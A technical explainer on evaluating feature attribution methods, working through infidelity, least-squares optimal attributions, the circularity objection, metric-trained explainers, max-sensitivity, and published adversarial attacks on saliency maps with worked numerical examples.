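The gradient predicts $3a + 2b$, so its error is $ab$ and its infidelity is the average of $a^2b^2$, which is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. Integrated gradients predicts $1.5a + b$, which is half of the main part of the drop, and its infidelity is $3.25 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1^4$, or about 0.0326. The gradient is now better by a factor of more than 300, although the model, the input and both attributions are the same as before.

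Which method has lower infidelity depends on the direction of the changes as well as their size. With noise of any standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient's infidelity in this example is $\sigma^4$ and that of integrated gradients is $3.25\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$, so the gradient's is always lower. Noise raises features as often as it lowers them, whereas every removal moves the input towards the baseline, the direction integrated gradients was designed for. If we move both features towards the baseline by the same fraction of the distance, the gradient is more accurate up to the halfway point and integrated gradients is more accurate beyond it.

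The ranking of the two methods can also change within a single family of perturbations. If we remove both features with probability $p$ and otherwise remove only one, the gradient's infidelity is $36p$ and that of integrated gradients is $9(1 - p)$. These are equal at $p = 1/5$, so an evaluator who removes both features in one draw out of ten will prefer the gradient, while one who does so in one draw out of three will prefer integrated gradients.

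Squaring the errors also affects the comparison. Over the three removals, the gradient makes one error of 6 and integrated gradients makes two errors of 3, so both have an average absolute error of 2. The gradient has the higher infidelity only because squaring gives more weight to a single large error than to two smaller ones. Yeh and colleagues mention that other loss functions are possible.

We can't tell from these results which attribution is right in general. Predicting what a slightly higher income would do to an applicant's score requires an attribution that does well under small changes, while explaining why the score differs from a reference applicant's requires one that does well when whole features are replaced. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a tension between fidelity to the model at the input itself and fidelity averaged over the neighbourhood that the perturbations define.

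### Using masks for global-form attributions

The definition multiplies scores by input changes, so it requires scores in local form. For removals there is an equivalent version that takes global-form scores directly. Let $z$ be a mask with a 1 for each feature to remove and a 0 for each feature to keep. The change in feature $i$ is then $I_i = z_i(x_i - x'_i)$. If $g_i = (x_i - x'_i)\phi_i$ is the global-form score, the predicted drop becomes

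$$\phi^\top I = \sum_i z_i (x_i - x'_i)\phi_i = z^\top g$$

which is just the sum of the scores of the removed features. The rest of the calculation stays the same, and so does the result. For the gradient, whose global form is $(6, 6)$, the three masks give predictions of 6, 6 and 12, as in the table above.

Yeh and colleagues use this version for square patches, with a baseline of zero. It helps with images such as MNIST digits, where most of the background is already black. Removing a black pixel does not change the input, so the entry of $I$ for that pixel is always zero and its local score has no effect on the original formula. This also causes trouble when inverting the matrix used to calculate the attribution with the lowest infidelity. In the mask version, $z_i$ can still be 1 for a black pixel, so a nonzero global score there adds to the error, as it should, because removing the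 pixel has no effect.

Mistakenly pairing masks with local-form scores produces a plausible number that means very little. In the product example, the gradient's local scores would give predictions of 3, 2 and 5 and an "infidelity" of about 8.7, while the local scores of integrated gradients would give about 19.2. This mistake lowers the gradient's result, raises that of integrated gradients and reverses their order.

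Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing local and global attributions separately, because the two describe somewhat different things. In their main experiments, they evaluated local attributions with the noisy baseline and global attributions with square patches. They tested local attributions only on MNIST, because they considered the effect of changing a pixel's value more meaningful in a greyscale image than in a colour one.

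### The all-zero attribution as a reference

An attribution of all zeros always predicts that the output will stay the same. Its error on each draw is therefore the whole change in output, and its infidelity is the mean squared output change:

$$\text{INFD}(0, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu_I}\left[\left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)^2\right]$$

The infidelity we would get with no explanation at all depends only on the model, the input and the perturbations, so it is a useful reference for the other scores. Under the three removals in the product example it is 36, because the output always falls by 6 and infidelity squares the error.

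The next table gives it for several distributions. The two baselines in the third row are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, each with probability one half, and the noise in the last two rows has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Perturbation distribution | Gradient | Integrated gradients | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline, (0, 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Three removals, equally likely | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Two baselines | 20 | 1.125 | 30.5 |
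| Noisy baseline around (0, 0) | 36.13 | 0.0326 | 36.00 |
| Noise around the input | 0.0001 | 0.0326 | 0.1301 |

Integrated gradients has the same infidelity, 0.0326, in the last two rows, but it predicts nearly all of the change with the noisy baseline and only about half of each change with noise around the input. Its infidelity is therefore less than a thousandth of the all-zero score in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. With the noisy baseline, the gradient's infidelity is slightly higher than that of all zeros, so an attribution can be worse than no explanation.

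Raw values also depend on the units of the output. If the loan model reports the probability of default as a percentage instead of a fraction, every output change is 100 times as large and every infidelity is 10,000 times as large. Dividing by the all-zero score removes this effect. Under the three removals, the ratio is one third for the gradient and one sixth for integrated gradients.

A raw value may be low simply because the model barely responds to the perturbations, or high because it responds strongly, so raw values are unsuitable for comparing models or datasets. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, evaluated eleven attribution methods on 4,000 images from each of three datasets. The infidelity of the gradient was 38,000 on MNIST, 1.8 million on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing)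 and 120 million on CIFAR-10. The first two values differ widely even though the networks had the same architecture. These figures don't show that the gradient explains the MNIST digit classifier thousands of times better than it explains the CIFAR-10 classifier.

Comparisons within one of these datasets are more meaningful, since all the methods explain the same model. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues report an infidelity of 900 for their own method, 1,700 for integrated gradients and 660,000 for LIME. But the ranking alone does not show whether the best method has lower infidelity than an attribution of all zeros.

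Yeh and colleagues' results also differ across datasets, although they first multiplied each attribution by the single number that minimizes its infidelity. For integrated gradients in global form, they report infidelities of 1.88 on MNIST, 16.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet. For the same method on MNIST, Chen and colleagues report a value about 900 times as large. Without the details of each calculation, we can't learn much about integrated gradients from either number.

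### Settings in recent papers

Recent papers that report "infidelity" may use very different tests. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients that chooses its path by following the model's predicted probabilities. The paper estimates infidelity on ImageNet photographs from 50 draws of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02, and measures the change in the logit, the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. Noise this small mainly tests how well the attribution scores describe the model very close to the input.

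Many methods are hard to tell apart under this test. On the network ResNet-18, seven of the eleven methods scored between 0.057 and 0.063. Four versions of Martino and Tschiatschek's own method all scored 0.058 on that network, although their scores on the insertion metric ranged from 0.347 to 0.492.

One possible reason is that the attributions all predict almost no change, which would put their infidelity close to that of an all-zero attribution. Suppose a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 equal global-form scores that add up to 10. When multiplied by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, these scores typically predict a logit change of about 0.0005. An infidelity of 0.058 corresponds to a typical error of 0.24, so such small predictions would barely affect it. Real attributions predict larger changes because they contain large positive and negative scores that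 partly cancel in the sum. Comparing them with an all-zero attribution would show how much they reduce the error.

Units may explain some of the remaining differences. Martino and Tschiatschek multiply the noise by each method's original signed scores. Integrated gradients' scores already include the distance from the baseline, while SmoothGrad's are averaged gradients, which are in local form. Very large scores also lead to very large errors. One competing method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, had an infidelity of 3,810 on ResNet-18.

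Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, make much larger changes by replacing square patches of ImageNet photographs with random values from the full pixel range. They also rescale each attribution before computing its infidelity. They consider infidelity especially suitable for images because neighbouring pixels form edges, textures and parts of objects, and a patch changes many of them together. Random values remove what was in the patch, as the black fill used by Yeh and colleagues does, but they also add visual noise. With either fill, the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data.

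The gradient's average infidelity in the tests was 83 on ResNet-50, 100 on VGG11 and 8.9 on PVT, a transformer network. It also varied widely between photographs. On ResNet-50 the standard deviation was 68, nearly as large as the average, so a few pictures that the model responds to strongly can greatly affect the average.

Both papers tested integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on ResNet-50. With small Gaussian noise, infidelity was 0.232 for integrated gradients and 0.147 for SmoothGrad. With random patches, it was 66.8 and 66.9. SmoothGrad did clearly better in the first test, but the two methods were nearly equal in the second. The papers also differ in whether they rescale the attributions, so the perturbations may not be the only reason the results differ.

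Satkiewicz and colleagues caution that any perturbation distribution introduces its own bias into the evaluation. They were discussing faithfulness correlation, which they computed by perturbing patches instead of scattered pixels, and they interpret their results as faithfulness under that particular procedure. The caution applies equally to infidelity, and Sarpong and Commey list dependence on the perturbation distribution as infidelity's main limitation.

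## Which attribution has the lowest infidelity

Once the evaluator has chosen a perturbation distribution, we can calculate the attribution with the lowest infidelity by solving a least-squares problem, the same kind used to fit a line to data. Each perturbation is a data point, the changes to the features are the explanatory variables, and the drop in the model's output is the value to predict. The attribution scores are the fitted coefficients. There is no intercept, because the predicted drop must be zero when no feature changes.

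### The least-squares solution

Let $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ be the actual drop in output. Multiplying out the square in the definition gives

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \phi^\top M \phi - 2\phi^\top b + c, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[II^\top],\quad b = \mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)],\quad c = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(I)^2]$$

The matrix $M$ holds the average product of the changes to each pair of features, so it records how much each feature changes and which ones change together. The vector $b$ records how strongly each feature's changes go along with drops in output, and $c$ is the infidelity of the all-zero attribution. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $M\phi = b$, so if $M$ has an inverse, the best attribution is

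$$\phi^* = M^{-1}b$$

The inverse corrects for features that change together. Without it, a feature would get credit for drops caused by other features removed at the same time.

Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues is the same formula in another form. They replace $\Delta(I)$ with $I^\top \text{IG}(I)$, where $\text{IG}(I)$ is the average gradient on the line from $x - I$ to $x$:

$$\phi^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[II^\top\,\text{IG}(I)\right]$$

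In this form, the optimum is a kind of weighted average of integrated gradients, with each altered input as a baseline and the matrices $II^\top$ as weights. Replacing integrated gradients with any other attribution that satisfies completeness between $x - I$ and $x$ gives the same result, and the first formula needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

For the three equally likely removals in the product example, the perturbations are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the drop is always 6. After multiplying by 3 to clear the fractions, the equations are

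$$8\phi_1 + 6\phi_2 = 24, \qquad 6\phi_1 + 18\phi_2 = 36$$

The solution is $(2, 4/3)$, or $(4, 4)$ in global form. It predicts drops of 4, 4 and 8, each off by 2, so its infidelity is 4. The infidelity is 6 for integrated gradients and 12 for the gradient.

The infidelity of any other attribution is the minimum plus a penalty for differing from the optimum:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \text{INFD}(\phi^*) + (\phi - \phi^*)^\top M (\phi - \phi^*)$$

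The penalty is the mean squared difference between an attribution's predictions and the optimum's. It is 2 for integrated gradients and 8 for the gradient. Ranking attributions by infidelity is therefore the same as ranking them by how closely their predictions match the optimum's.

### When the matrix has no inverse

If the perturbations leave some combination of scores untested, $M$ has no inverse and many attributions tie for the lowest infidelity. This always happens with a single fixed baseline and more than one feature. In these cases, Yeh and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which gives the tied attribution with the smallest sum of squared scores. Alternatively, they add a small number to each diagonal entry of $M$, which has nearly the same effect.

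Either method gives a definite answer, but that answer depends partly on the units of the scores. With the single baseline $(0, 0)$ in the product example, the pseudo-inverse gives $(12/13, 18/13)$, or about $(1.85, 4.15)$ in global form. If we instead use masks, so that the scores are already in global form, the pseudo-inverse gives $(3, 3)$. Both attributions have zero infidelity, and nothing in the model favours one over the other.

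The size of the matrix can also be a problem. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries. For ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues grouped the pixels into 2 by 2 blocks, which makes the matrix 16 times smaller.

### Existing methods as optimal attributions

Propositions 2.2 to 2.5 give perturbations for which familiar attributions are optimal. Proposition 2.2 states that any complete attribution is optimal for a single fixed baseline. Yeh and colleagues' examples include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, the last two of which pass scores backwards through a network.

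In Propositions 2.3 and 2.4, each draw changes only one feature. The matrix $M$ is then diagonal, so we can find each score separately by dividing the drop in output by the change in the feature. As the change shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the partial derivative, so the gradient is optimal. If each draw sets one feature to zero, the optimal attribution, in global form, is occlusion.

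Shapley values require draws that remove whole subsets of features. With $d$ features in total, Proposition 2.5 gives each subset of $k$ features a probability proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

For example, with ten features, any given single feature is 70 times as likely to be drawn as any given group of five. For the empty subset and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the formula does not define a probability distribution over all subsets. Shanklin and colleagues, who use the same weights to analyse the loan procedure, apply them only to the other subsets.

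KernelSHAP, the least-squares version of SHAP, treats the infinite weights as constraints, so the predictions for the empty and full subsets must be exactly right. The prediction for the empty subset is always right, because the scores predict no drop when nothing is removed. For the full subset, the scores must satisfy completeness.

This constraint changes which attribution has the lowest infidelity. In the product example, the only subsets in between are $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ alone, and an unconstrained fit to these gives $(6, 6)$ in global form, which is occlusion. Requiring the scores to sum to 6 gives $(3, 3)$, the Shapley values. In general, the constraint shifts every global-form score by the same amount. Shapley values therefore have the lowest infidelity of any complete attribution under these weights, but an attribution that isn't complete may have lower infidelity on the subsets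 in between.

| Perturbations | Lowest infidelity | Product example, global form |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | Any complete attribution | Any pair summing to 6 |
| Tiny change to one feature | Gradient | (6, 6) |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion | (6, 6) |
| Subsets with Shapley weights, completeness required | Shapley values | (3, 3) |
| Three removals, equally likely | A new attribution | (4, 4) |

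### What the scores cannot express

The best attribution in the last row still has an infidelity of 4, because the two features interact. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for a removed feature and 0 for a kept one, the drop in output is

$$6z_1 + 6z_2 - 6z_1z_2$$

An attribution predicts $g_1z_1 + g_2z_2$, which has no term for the product. Its error is $g_1 - 6$ when we remove the first feature, $g_2 - 6$ when we remove the second, and $g_1 + g_2 - 6$ when we remove both. The third error minus the first two is 6 for any scores $g_1$ and $g_2$, so the scores only determine how that 6 is divided among the three errors. The sum of squared errors is smallest when each error has size 2.

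The gradient's infidelity is 12, of which 4 is unavoidable and 8 comes from the scores it assigns. If an evaluator reports only the 12, readers can't tell whether the attribution is poor or whether no attribution could describe the model well.

An attribution can have zero infidelity even when features interact, though. If we remove both features with probability $p$ and otherwise remove one of them at random, the lowest possible infidelity is $36p(1-p)/(1+3p)$. This is zero if we always or never remove both features, since one kind of removal alone doesn't reveal the interaction. It reaches its maximum of 4 at $p = 1/3$.

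Like interactions, a nonlinear response to a single feature can cause unavoidable error if the perturbations change that feature by different amounts. In the network from the first section, whose output levels off, lowering $x$ from 2 to 1 leaves the output unchanged, while lowering it from 2 to 0 reduces the output by 1, so no single score per unit of change predicts both results.

This conflict does not arise where the model is linear. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies scores for concepts, which are patterns found in a network's internal activations. It proves that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all have a perfect faithfulness correlation at the last layer, where the output depends linearly on the activations.

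*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) addresses the same limit by studying how much a user learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction. The common methods are not informative if the user knows little about the model beforehand, but they become informative if the user can assume the model is simple or robust. In our example, the scores $(4, 4)$ don't show whether the model multiplies its inputs or adds them, but someone who already knew it was additive could learn a lot from them.

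### The circularity objection

Since each perturbation distribution has its own optimal attribution, choosing the distribution can amount to choosing the winner. When we remove both features of the product example with probability $p$, the optimal global-form score for each feature is

$$\frac{6(1+p)}{1+3p}$$

This falls from 6 when $p = 0$ towards 3 as $p$ approaches 1. Any pair of equal scores between those values is therefore the best attribution for some $p$. A researcher with a favourite method could look for perturbations that give it low infidelity, then present the result as evidence that the method is faithful.

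A method can also minimize infidelity without being designed to. With Gaussian noise around the input, the optimal attribution is the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which SmoothGrad computes if it uses the same noise. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than integrated gradients in Martino and Tschiatschek's test with small noise.

Yeh and colleagues computed the optimal attributions for two of their own distributions. They called the one for the noisy baseline "Noisy Baseline" and the one for square patches "Square". The next table shows the infidelity of global-form attributions under square patches, averaged over 50 images from each dataset.

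| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

For local attributions on MNIST, measured with the noisy baseline perturbation, Noisy Baseline had an infidelity of 0.51, compared with 2.75 for integrated gradients and 4.12 for the gradient. The paper reports no SHAP result for ImageNet because KernelSHAP produced only noise on images that large.

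Yeh and colleagues had optimised Square and Noisy Baseline for the tests that scored them, so they expected each to have the lowest infidelity on its own test, and each did. These results confirm that the calculation worked, but they aren't independent evidence that the attributions are good. As a further check, Yeh and colleagues drew perturbations with SHAP's weights, and SHAP then had the lowest infidelity. That supports the theory but also illustrates the objection, since Square lost its lead when the perturbations changed.

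The other rows are more informative, because those attributions were not fitted to square patches. SHAP came second on both datasets where it was run, perhaps because its own perturbations also remove groups of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored about 16. Yeh and colleagues had rescaled each attribution by a factor that could be zero, so none of the three could do worse than an all-zero attribution. Their similar scores may mean that all three were close to this limit and predicted very little.

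Low infidelity did not guarantee stability. Square had the lowest max-sensitivity of the global-form attributions on MNIST (0.24) but the highest on ImageNet (1.33).

### No free lunch

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises the argument. It shows that eight popular methods approximate the model with a linear one, and that they differ in where they approximate it and how they measure the error. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion minimise squared error over inputs with some features removed. SmoothGrad matches the model's gradient at noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients matches it along the line from the baseline. Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit this description.

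Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns the best approximation anywhere in the simpler class $\mathcal{G}$. Let $\ell(f, g, x)$ be the error of the simple model $g$ at the input $x$, and define

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x)$$

$d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because the explanation is a member of $\mathcal{G}$, so its worst-case error can't be smaller than the minimum. Some input must therefore have an error that large, and so must any neighbourhood containing that input.

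In the product example, even the best linear function with an intercept has an absolute error of 1.5 somewhere in the rectangle between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(2, 3)$. The gradient corresponds to the function $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 6$, which is exact whenever one feature keeps its actual value but gives $-6$ instead of 0 at the baseline.

The theorem proves only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it may be one no user cares about. It does not imply that all methods are equally good on average, as its name might suggest. It is vacuous when the model belongs to the simple class, because the minimum is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

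Han and colleagues also tested the idea on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change being better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and the gradient times the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The test used rankings rather than infidelity, so the best method's dependence on how the features are altered is not specific to squared error.

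To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation should exactly recover a model that is itself simple. For linear models with continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while integrated gradients and occlusion return the weights multiplied by the inputs. But this difference is largely one of local versus global form, and they show that a small change to the error function removes it for linear models. Their principle doesn't determine which neighbourhood to use for a nonlinear model, and they leave that choice to the context.

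### Choosing perturbations to fit the question

The usual reply to the circularity objection is that the choice of perturbations need not be arbitrary. If we want to know how the output would respond to small measurement errors, the perturbations should resemble those errors. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is then the best answer possible with one score per feature.

The US rules on loan rejections might supply reasons to choose one baseline over another. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules does not require a single method, but it gives two examples. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of only those at or slightly above the passing score.

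The purpose of the notice also matters. Legislators wanted it to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. Testing changes that an applicant could actually make would suit the second purpose. Shanklin and colleagues examine the Wells Fargo researchers' proposed procedure in this way and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices and leaves others open.

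This reply answers the objection only if the reasons are independent of the results. If everyone agrees on the perturbations, the optimal attribution is sure to have the lowest infidelity, so finding that it does is uninformative. The comparison is still useful for showing how far methods that need less computation fall short of the optimum, and how much error remains even at the optimum.

### Explainers trained on the metrics

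Researchers have trained neural networks to produce attributions that score well on metrics other than infidelity. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates attributions with existing methods, then discards near-duplicates and any attribution that does badly on one of ten faithfulness metrics. A second network, the explainer, first learns to imitate the remaining attributions and then learns to increase the correlation between the scores it assigns and the changes in the model's output.

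DeepFaith had the best or joint best average rank on all 12 tasks, which covered images, text and tables. But the ten metrics used to rank the methods had also filtered the training examples, so the circularity problem partly applies here too. DeepFaith also did not lead on every metric. Guo and colleagues' version of "infidelity" is a correlation, where higher is better, and it closely resembles their training objective. Yet for a network that classifies film reviews, DeepFaith scored lower on it than integrated gradients, at 0.038 compared with 0.324.

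Guo and colleagues prove that one attribution can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that a single attribution maximises the correlation for every collection of feature subsets. The three-feature model from the section on metric families is a counterexample to that assumption. Removing single features lowers its output by 6, 6 and 4, so a perfect correlation over single features requires the third feature to have the lowest score. Removing pairs lowers the output most when the pair includes the third feature, so a perfect correlation over pairs requires that feature to have the highest score.

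Once trained, the explainer no longer uses the model, which makes it fast. On one ImageNet task, it took about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 95 for integrated gradients. For the same reason, if someone replaced the model's weights, the explainer would keep producing the same maps until someone retrained it.

Møller and colleagues train their explainer on the insertion curve, using the same blurred and zeroed fillings that they later use for scoring. They also train it with random noise as a filling. Their score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. Their method had the highest average score over four networks, 0.494, but ranked fifth on one of them, VGG16. They suggest that this is because the explainer predicts each map without optimising it for that image. They defend training on the metric by pointing out that they vary both the filling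 and the number of features kept, and that the resulting maps are stable and change when the model's weights are randomised.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, used a more direct optimisation, adjusting a map for each image to maximise its insertion score. These maps had the highest insertion scores on every network tested, but they were fragmented and noisy. The same optimisation could also produce the target prediction from an entirely black image.

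For each image, they then found the network's internal channels that mattered most to the original prediction and switched them off until the predicted probability had fallen by at least half. With those channels off, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion scores. So the selected pixels produced the right output largely through features that the network had not relied on for the original image.

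The insertion metric's altered images depend on the ranking, so an optimiser can change the ranking to search for images with unusual effects. Infidelity does not allow such a search because the attribution cannot change which perturbed images are used. An attribution such as Square can still fit the model's responses to those images very closely.

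## How sensitivity is defined and what a low value means

Max-sensitivity measures the stability of attributions by comparing them with one another instead of with the model's outputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *How Sensitive are Sensitivity-Based Explanations?* before they added the infidelity measure.

### The largest change nearby

Let $\Phi(f, x)$ be the attribution that a method produces for the model $f$ at the input $x$. We take every input $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x$, run the method again at $y$, and measure how far the new attribution is from the original one. If we call this distance $D(y) = \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$, max-sensitivity is the largest value it takes:

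$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} D(y)$$

The evaluator chooses the radius and how to measure the two distances. Yeh and colleagues let each feature move by up to 0.1, so the neighbourhood is a box around the input. They can't test every point in the box, so they draw 50 at random, which may miss the point where the explanation changes most.

In the product example, the gradient at $(y_1, y_2)$ is $(y_2, y_1)$. If the input moves from $(2, 3)$ by $(a, b)$, the gradient changes by $(b, a)$, which has length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. This length is largest at the corners of the box, where both features have moved by 0.1, so the gradient's max-sensitivity is about 0.141. The local form of integrated gradients is $(y_2/2, y_1/2)$, which changes half as much, so its max-sensitivity is about 0.071.

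Integrated gradients has half the max-sensitivity of the other method only because its scores are half as large. The original attributions have lengths of 3.61 and 1.80, and dividing each max-sensitivity by the corresponding length gives about 0.039 for both methods. Any method could halve its max-sensitivity by halving its scores, so Yeh and colleagues scale attributions to unit length before they compare methods.

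Local and global forms still give different results after this division. In global form, both methods give each feature a score proportional to $y_1y_2$, and the result is about 0.085 for both. The global scores contain the input, so they change when the input changes, even if the slopes stay the same.

### Slopes and ratios

A more familiar way to measure how fast the scores change is to take the derivative of every score with respect to every feature and compute the norm (the overall size) of the resulting matrix. But this describes only infinitely small changes to the features, and it misses sudden jumps in the scores.

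Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, had proposed a measure that covers a whole neighbourhood. It divides the change in the attribution by the distance that the input moved:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

This is called the local Lipschitz ratio because a Lipschitz function is one whose rate of change has an upper limit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the $y$ that gives the largest ratio, using an optimiser that can run the attribution method up to 200 times, or up to 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They say that no single value of the ratio is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods.

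The ratio gives an upper bound on max-sensitivity. For any $y$ in the neighbourhood, the change in the attribution is the ratio at $y$ times the distance moved. The ratio is at most $L(x)$ and the distance at most $r$, so

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(\Phi, f, x, r) \le L(x)\, r$$

For the gradient in the product example, the ratio is 1 everywhere. The corners of the box are at a straight-line distance of 0.141, so the bound equals the max-sensitivity. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) describes max-sensitivity as a lower bound on the Lipschitz ratio, which is correct once we divide max-sensitivity by $r$.

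The measures come apart in networks built from ReLUs, whose gradient can jump. The levelled-off network from the first section has a gradient of 1 just below $x = 1$ and 0 above it. With a radius of 0.1, the three measures of the gradient's stability are:

| Measure | At $x = 2$ | At $x = 1.05$ | At $x = 1.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the attribution's derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
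| Max-sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The derivative is zero at all three inputs, although the attribution jumps from 0 to 1 very close to two of them. The ratio detects the jump but grows without limit as the input approaches it, because the same change is divided by a shrinking distance. Max-sensitivity cannot exceed the size of the jump. More generally, Yeh and colleagues point out that if the scores are bounded, max-sensitivity is finite even where the ratio is not, which makes it easier to estimate.

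### Maximum or average

A single unusual neighbour can determine the maximum. At $x = 1.09$ in the same network, only 5% of the neighbourhood lies below the jump, but the gradient's max-sensitivity is still 1. The January preprint therefore also defined average sensitivity, which weights each neighbour by a probability distribution $P_x$ centred on the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{AVG}}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \int_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|\, P_x(y)\, dy$$

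With a uniform distribution, the average is 0.05 at $x = 1.09$. In the product example, it is about 0.077 for the gradient and 0.038 for integrated gradients, so the average depends on the scale of the scores, as the maximum does.

Later papers disagree about who introduced average sensitivity. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) credits Bhatt and colleagues, while *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) credits Yeh and colleagues with both versions. The preprint by Yeh and colleagues appeared in January 2019, more than a year before the paper by Bhatt and colleagues. The definition in the later paper also differs, because it uses only actual data points with the same prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already used data points as neighbours for the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, because adding a small amount to a categorical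 feature makes little sense.

Evaluators still report both numbers. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, adds uniform noise to each kind of input separately and recomputes the explanation after each draw. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues for keeping the maximum when decisions have serious consequences, because an acceptable average can hide one large deviation.

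### Attacks on saliency maps

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) give the example of a doctor who might use an image's saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. A second image could look identical and also receive the label "malignant", but produce a map that highlights a different area. The paper shows that an attacker can create such images.

Their attack searches for a small change to a picture that alters the saliency map as much as possible while the predicted label stays the same. It takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the original and altered maps, and no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally most important, another shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third moves the scores to a region the attacker chooses.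 In one picture of a lorry, the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the lorry, while the network still classified the picture correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Even without an attacker, randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in common between the old and new maps. This figure makes the maps seem less stable than they look, because pixels near the cut-off can leave the top 1,000 after a tiny change in their scores. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially.

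Deliberate attacks do much more damage because small changes to many pixels can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and passes it through a curved function $g$. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes every gradient score by the same proportion, approximately

$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Suppose the weights have equal size and $w$ has length 1. An attacker who moves each of $d$ features by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight makes $w^\top\delta$ equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, whereas moving each feature by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction typically makes it about $\varepsilon$ in size. For a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, the attack is about 388 times as strong. All the scores in this simple model grow or shrink together, so the map keeps its pattern. Changing the pattern requires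 a more complicated network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar case with a photograph of a bull mastiff. A barely visible change lowered the network's probability for the breed from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient's map look very different. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that the gradient's max-sensitivity, measured as relative change, was 3 to 14 times that of the model's output, depending on the radius. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey described this kind of manipulation as well documented.

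Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a more basic reason than security to want stable attributions, which is that people often use an explanation of one prediction to understand similar cases. For example, telling a loan applicant that debt was the main reason for a rejection is of little use if earning one dollar more would have made income the main reason.

### Stable attributions can be wrong

A method that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, even if the scores don't depend on the model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Zero can also be the correct result, since the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere.

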